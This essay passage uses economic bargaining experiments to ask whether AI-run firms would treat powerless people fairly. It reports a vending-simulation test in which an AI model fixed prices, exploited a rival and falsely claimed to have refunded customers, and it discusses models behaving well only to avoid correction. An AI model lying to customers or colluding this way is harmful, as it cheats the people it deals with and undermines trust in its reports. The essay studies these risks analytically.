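Higher ultimatum offers could reflect a greater fear of refusal. The follow-up, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), is more useful here because it included the dictator game, in which the receiver cannot refuse. The researchers measured market integration by the share of food that households bought rather than grew, gathered or hunted. People in more market-integrated societies gave more in the dictator game, as did followers of a world religion such as Christianity or Islam.

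This supports the character reading, but it is a correlation across a small number of societies. Places with more trade also tend to have more schools and closer contact with the state, and communities that already dealt fairly with strangers may have attracted traders. The receivers had no power in the game, but they were usually members of the giver's own community, not a group that the giver's society had stopped needing.

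Comparisons between countries suggest the opposite. Christoph Engel's 2011 review of dictator experiments found that people in more developed countries give less. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017) pooled 96 results from ultimatum games, where the recipient can veto the offer, with 144 from dictator games, where the recipient can't, covering about 30 countries. Offers in the two games differed more clearly in more developed countries. If trade had taught people there to be fair for its own sake, we would expect removing the veto to make less difference.

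These results don't cancel Henrich's, because national wealth is different from market integration. The differences between a village that buys half its food and one that buys none are unlike those between Germany and Kenya. People may learn to deal fairly with strangers through some trade, and then learn in a fully commercial society to notice when they don't have to. The evidence is too mixed to rely on habits of trade to protect people who have left the market.

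### The price of a mouse

Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013) tested whether being in a market can make people behave worse. Participants in Germany could take €10 and let the experimenters kill a healthy young mouse, or give up the money to save the mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment. When people decided alone, about 46% took the money.

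Other participants decided in a market, where a seller who had charge of a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20. If they agreed on a price, the mouse died. About 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less, compared with about 76% in a larger market with several buyers and sellers. Falk and Szech suggest that traders share the guilt, see others trading, and concentrate on the price. In the larger market they can also tell themselves that somebody else would have made the deal.

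The mouse is in the same position as Güth and van Damme's third player, since it dies when two parties who want something from each other make a bargain. But the experiment may not show that markets were responsible, because traders had several rounds to make a deal, while people who decided alone chose once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the original difference, then let people make the choice repeatedly without a market. They concluded that repetition, not trading, had weakened people's scruples.

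If repetition alone makes people more willing to harm a third party, such as the mouse, for money, then markets are not to blame, but the third party is in danger with or without them. A firm's managers, human or artificial, make the same kinds of decision every day.

Bargainers will sometimes give up money to protect an outsider. In *The Role of Morals in Three-Player Ultimatum Games* (Casal, Fallucchi and Quercia, 2018), proposers could enlarge the sum being divided at the expense of a charity that provides emergency aid. Responders were unwilling to go along with this only when they knew fully what the proposer had done to the charity, and they then refused more often the greater the harm. Public reporting on how AI-run firms treated people might therefore help, as long as the firms' trading partners cared and could afford to turn down the business.

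### Language models in the same games

Researchers have had language models, the systems behind chatbots, play these games, and the early results made the models look good. In *A Turing Test of Whether AI Chatbots Are Behaviorally Similar to Humans* (2024), Mei, Xie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a set of classic games 30 times each and compared its choices with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. GPT-4 was often more generous and cooperative than the typical person.

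Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared models that reason at length before answering with models that don't, using six games that included the dictator and ultimatum games. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish players who behaved badly. In a game where players could keep their points or put them into a pool that benefited everyone, GPT-4o shared 96% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 shared 20%. These models are now old, and their successors were trained differently, but the result shows that a system can become better at working out its interests and less generous at the same time.

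Neither result is strong evidence of what a model would do with real power. Models learn from text that includes thousands of papers about these games, so a model that offers half may only be repeating the familiar answer. It also has nothing to spend its winnings on, and Forsythe and colleagues found that even with people, the ultimatum game didn't give consistent results unless the players got real money.

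Giving a model a business to run is a better test. The company Andon Labs has models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, made more money than any model the company had tested before. It also fixed prices with competitors, took advantage of one that was desperate for stock, and told customers it had refunded them when it hadn't.

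An unhappy customer in that simulation could do almost nothing to the shop, and the model treated her accordingly. The model may have realised that the customers weren't real, which would make its conduct less alarming. The instructions also invited ruthlessness, but an owner who wanted profits above all might give an AI-run firm very similar ones.

### When AI agents bargain for people

People who are bad at bargaining could send an AI agent in their place. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with such agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that this could help the less experienced party. Someone who buys a house once a decade normally faces professionals who do it every week. An agent that drew on millions of past sales could give her the skill of a frequent buyer. The agent would need to know what she wanted and act faithfully on it. This is harder when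 it represents a home buyer, who cares about dozens of things, than when it represents a seller, who mostly wants a good price quickly.

If AI agents bargained for people, those with better agents would gain more. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain with each other as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models got significantly better deals than others, and some made costly mistakes, such as spending more than their users' budgets.

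Anthropic tested this with real belongings in *Project Deal*, a week-long market among staff at its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and did all the negotiating. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

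Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, and nobody knew which model they had. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the stronger agents negotiated better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not realize they were getting worse deals. Participants rated the fairness of their deals at around 4 out of 7.

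The market had only 69 participants, all colleagues at an AI company, and they were trading things they could easily do without. The losers probably still gained from most of their deals, since their agents could have walked away. But people use bargaining power by refusing, complaining or going elsewhere, all of which depend on noticing a bad deal. As AI agents negotiate more deals with each other, people could lose this power even while firms still want their money.

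A better agent helps only people who have something to bargain over, so even the best negotiator can't get a job for someone no firm would gain from hiring.

### Concern for people in place of bargaining power

Developers can shape an AI system's character before giving it any power, which nobody could do with a Highland landlord. If an AI system cared about people for their own sake, it would treat them well whether or not they were useful. This protection wouldn't weaken as wages fell or depend on AI systems fearing one another.

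Anthropic has reported encouraging results from training of this kind. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older Claude model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma yourself. Training such models on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved scores on that test but not behaviour in separate audits.

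A model can learn good conduct in one setting and carry it into another, at least when its training includes reasons as well as correct answers. This is the most hopeful evidence that trained-in values could protect people who have no leverage. But the models were responding to written scenarios, where they gave up little by refraining from misconduct.

Other results are less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A system might therefore be considerate to everyone it talks to, but not to the people affected when it decides how much farmland a mining company should buy. Most people who lost out to AI-run firms would never talk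 to the systems making the decisions.

The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over and some didn't. For people without bargaining power, it matters whether anyone can tell in advance which training will carry over. Developers can check a model's behaviour in many situations, but they care most about situations that have never occurred, in which no human can stop the system or penalise it for what it does.

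Even if an AI's concern for the powerless generalised perfectly, its owners' instructions might still take priority. If a few people own the AI, its concern for everyone else helps only if it will sometimes refuse its owners. Owners might not want to buy such a system, and people who worry about losing control of AI also have reason to be wary of one that overrides its instructions.

Competition would also tend to work against generous firms. If two AI-run firms earn the same returns, but one gives 1% of its capital each year to people who can offer it nothing, after a century that firm will be about 37% as large as the other. Generous firms could keep up if every firm had to give the same share, or if their giving brought them business. Otherwise, the firms that gave least would tend to end up owning most of the economy.

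A developer can also replace a system with one that has different values. People can use bargaining power with whoever is in charge, but they can rely on a system's concern for them only if each new version inherits it. If each generation had a 99% chance of inheriting this concern, the chance of it lasting through 100 generations would be about 37%. Developers could correct a failure, but only while they could still retrain the systems.

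### What games with small stakes leave out

In most of these experiments, people divided about $10. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* used much larger sums and found that refusals of equally unfair offers approached zero as the stakes rose. Turning down 5% of $10 costs 50 cents, which many people will pay to punish an unfair offer, but turning down 5% of $10 million costs $500,000. So even people who kept a veto over AI-run firms might not be able to afford to use it.

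*Proportion offered in the dictator and ultimatum games decreases with amount* reports that people offered a smaller share of larger sums, and a smaller share to people who were more socially distant from them. If an AI system that controlled most of the world's wealth behaved the same way, it would probably offer humans a small share, because the sum would be very large and humans would be very different from it.

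A small share of a very large sum can still be a lot of money. Suppose the world economy produced $1,000 trillion a year, roughly ten times what it does now, and whoever controlled it gave 1% to the other eight billion people. Each would get $1,250 a year. That would keep many of them alive at today's prices, but AI-run firms might have bid up the price of land and food. At the 20% that dictators typically give in dictator-game experiments, each person would get $25,000 a year.

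But the rules of the laboratory also limit how badly anyone can behave. List's dictators could take $5 from a stranger, but they couldn't take her house or stop her from going home to a country with police and courts. The experimenter decided what each player could do, and no player could overrule him. No player risked going hungry or had a rival who would grow stronger if the player held back.

Tests of AI systems have a similar limit. So far, developers have been able to retrain or delete any system that behaves badly, so a system that treats people well may care about them or may only be avoiding correction. Researchers can try to find out which by convincing a system that nobody is watching, or by examining its internal workings. They can't test it by giving it the power to take everything, because nobody could end the experiment if it did.
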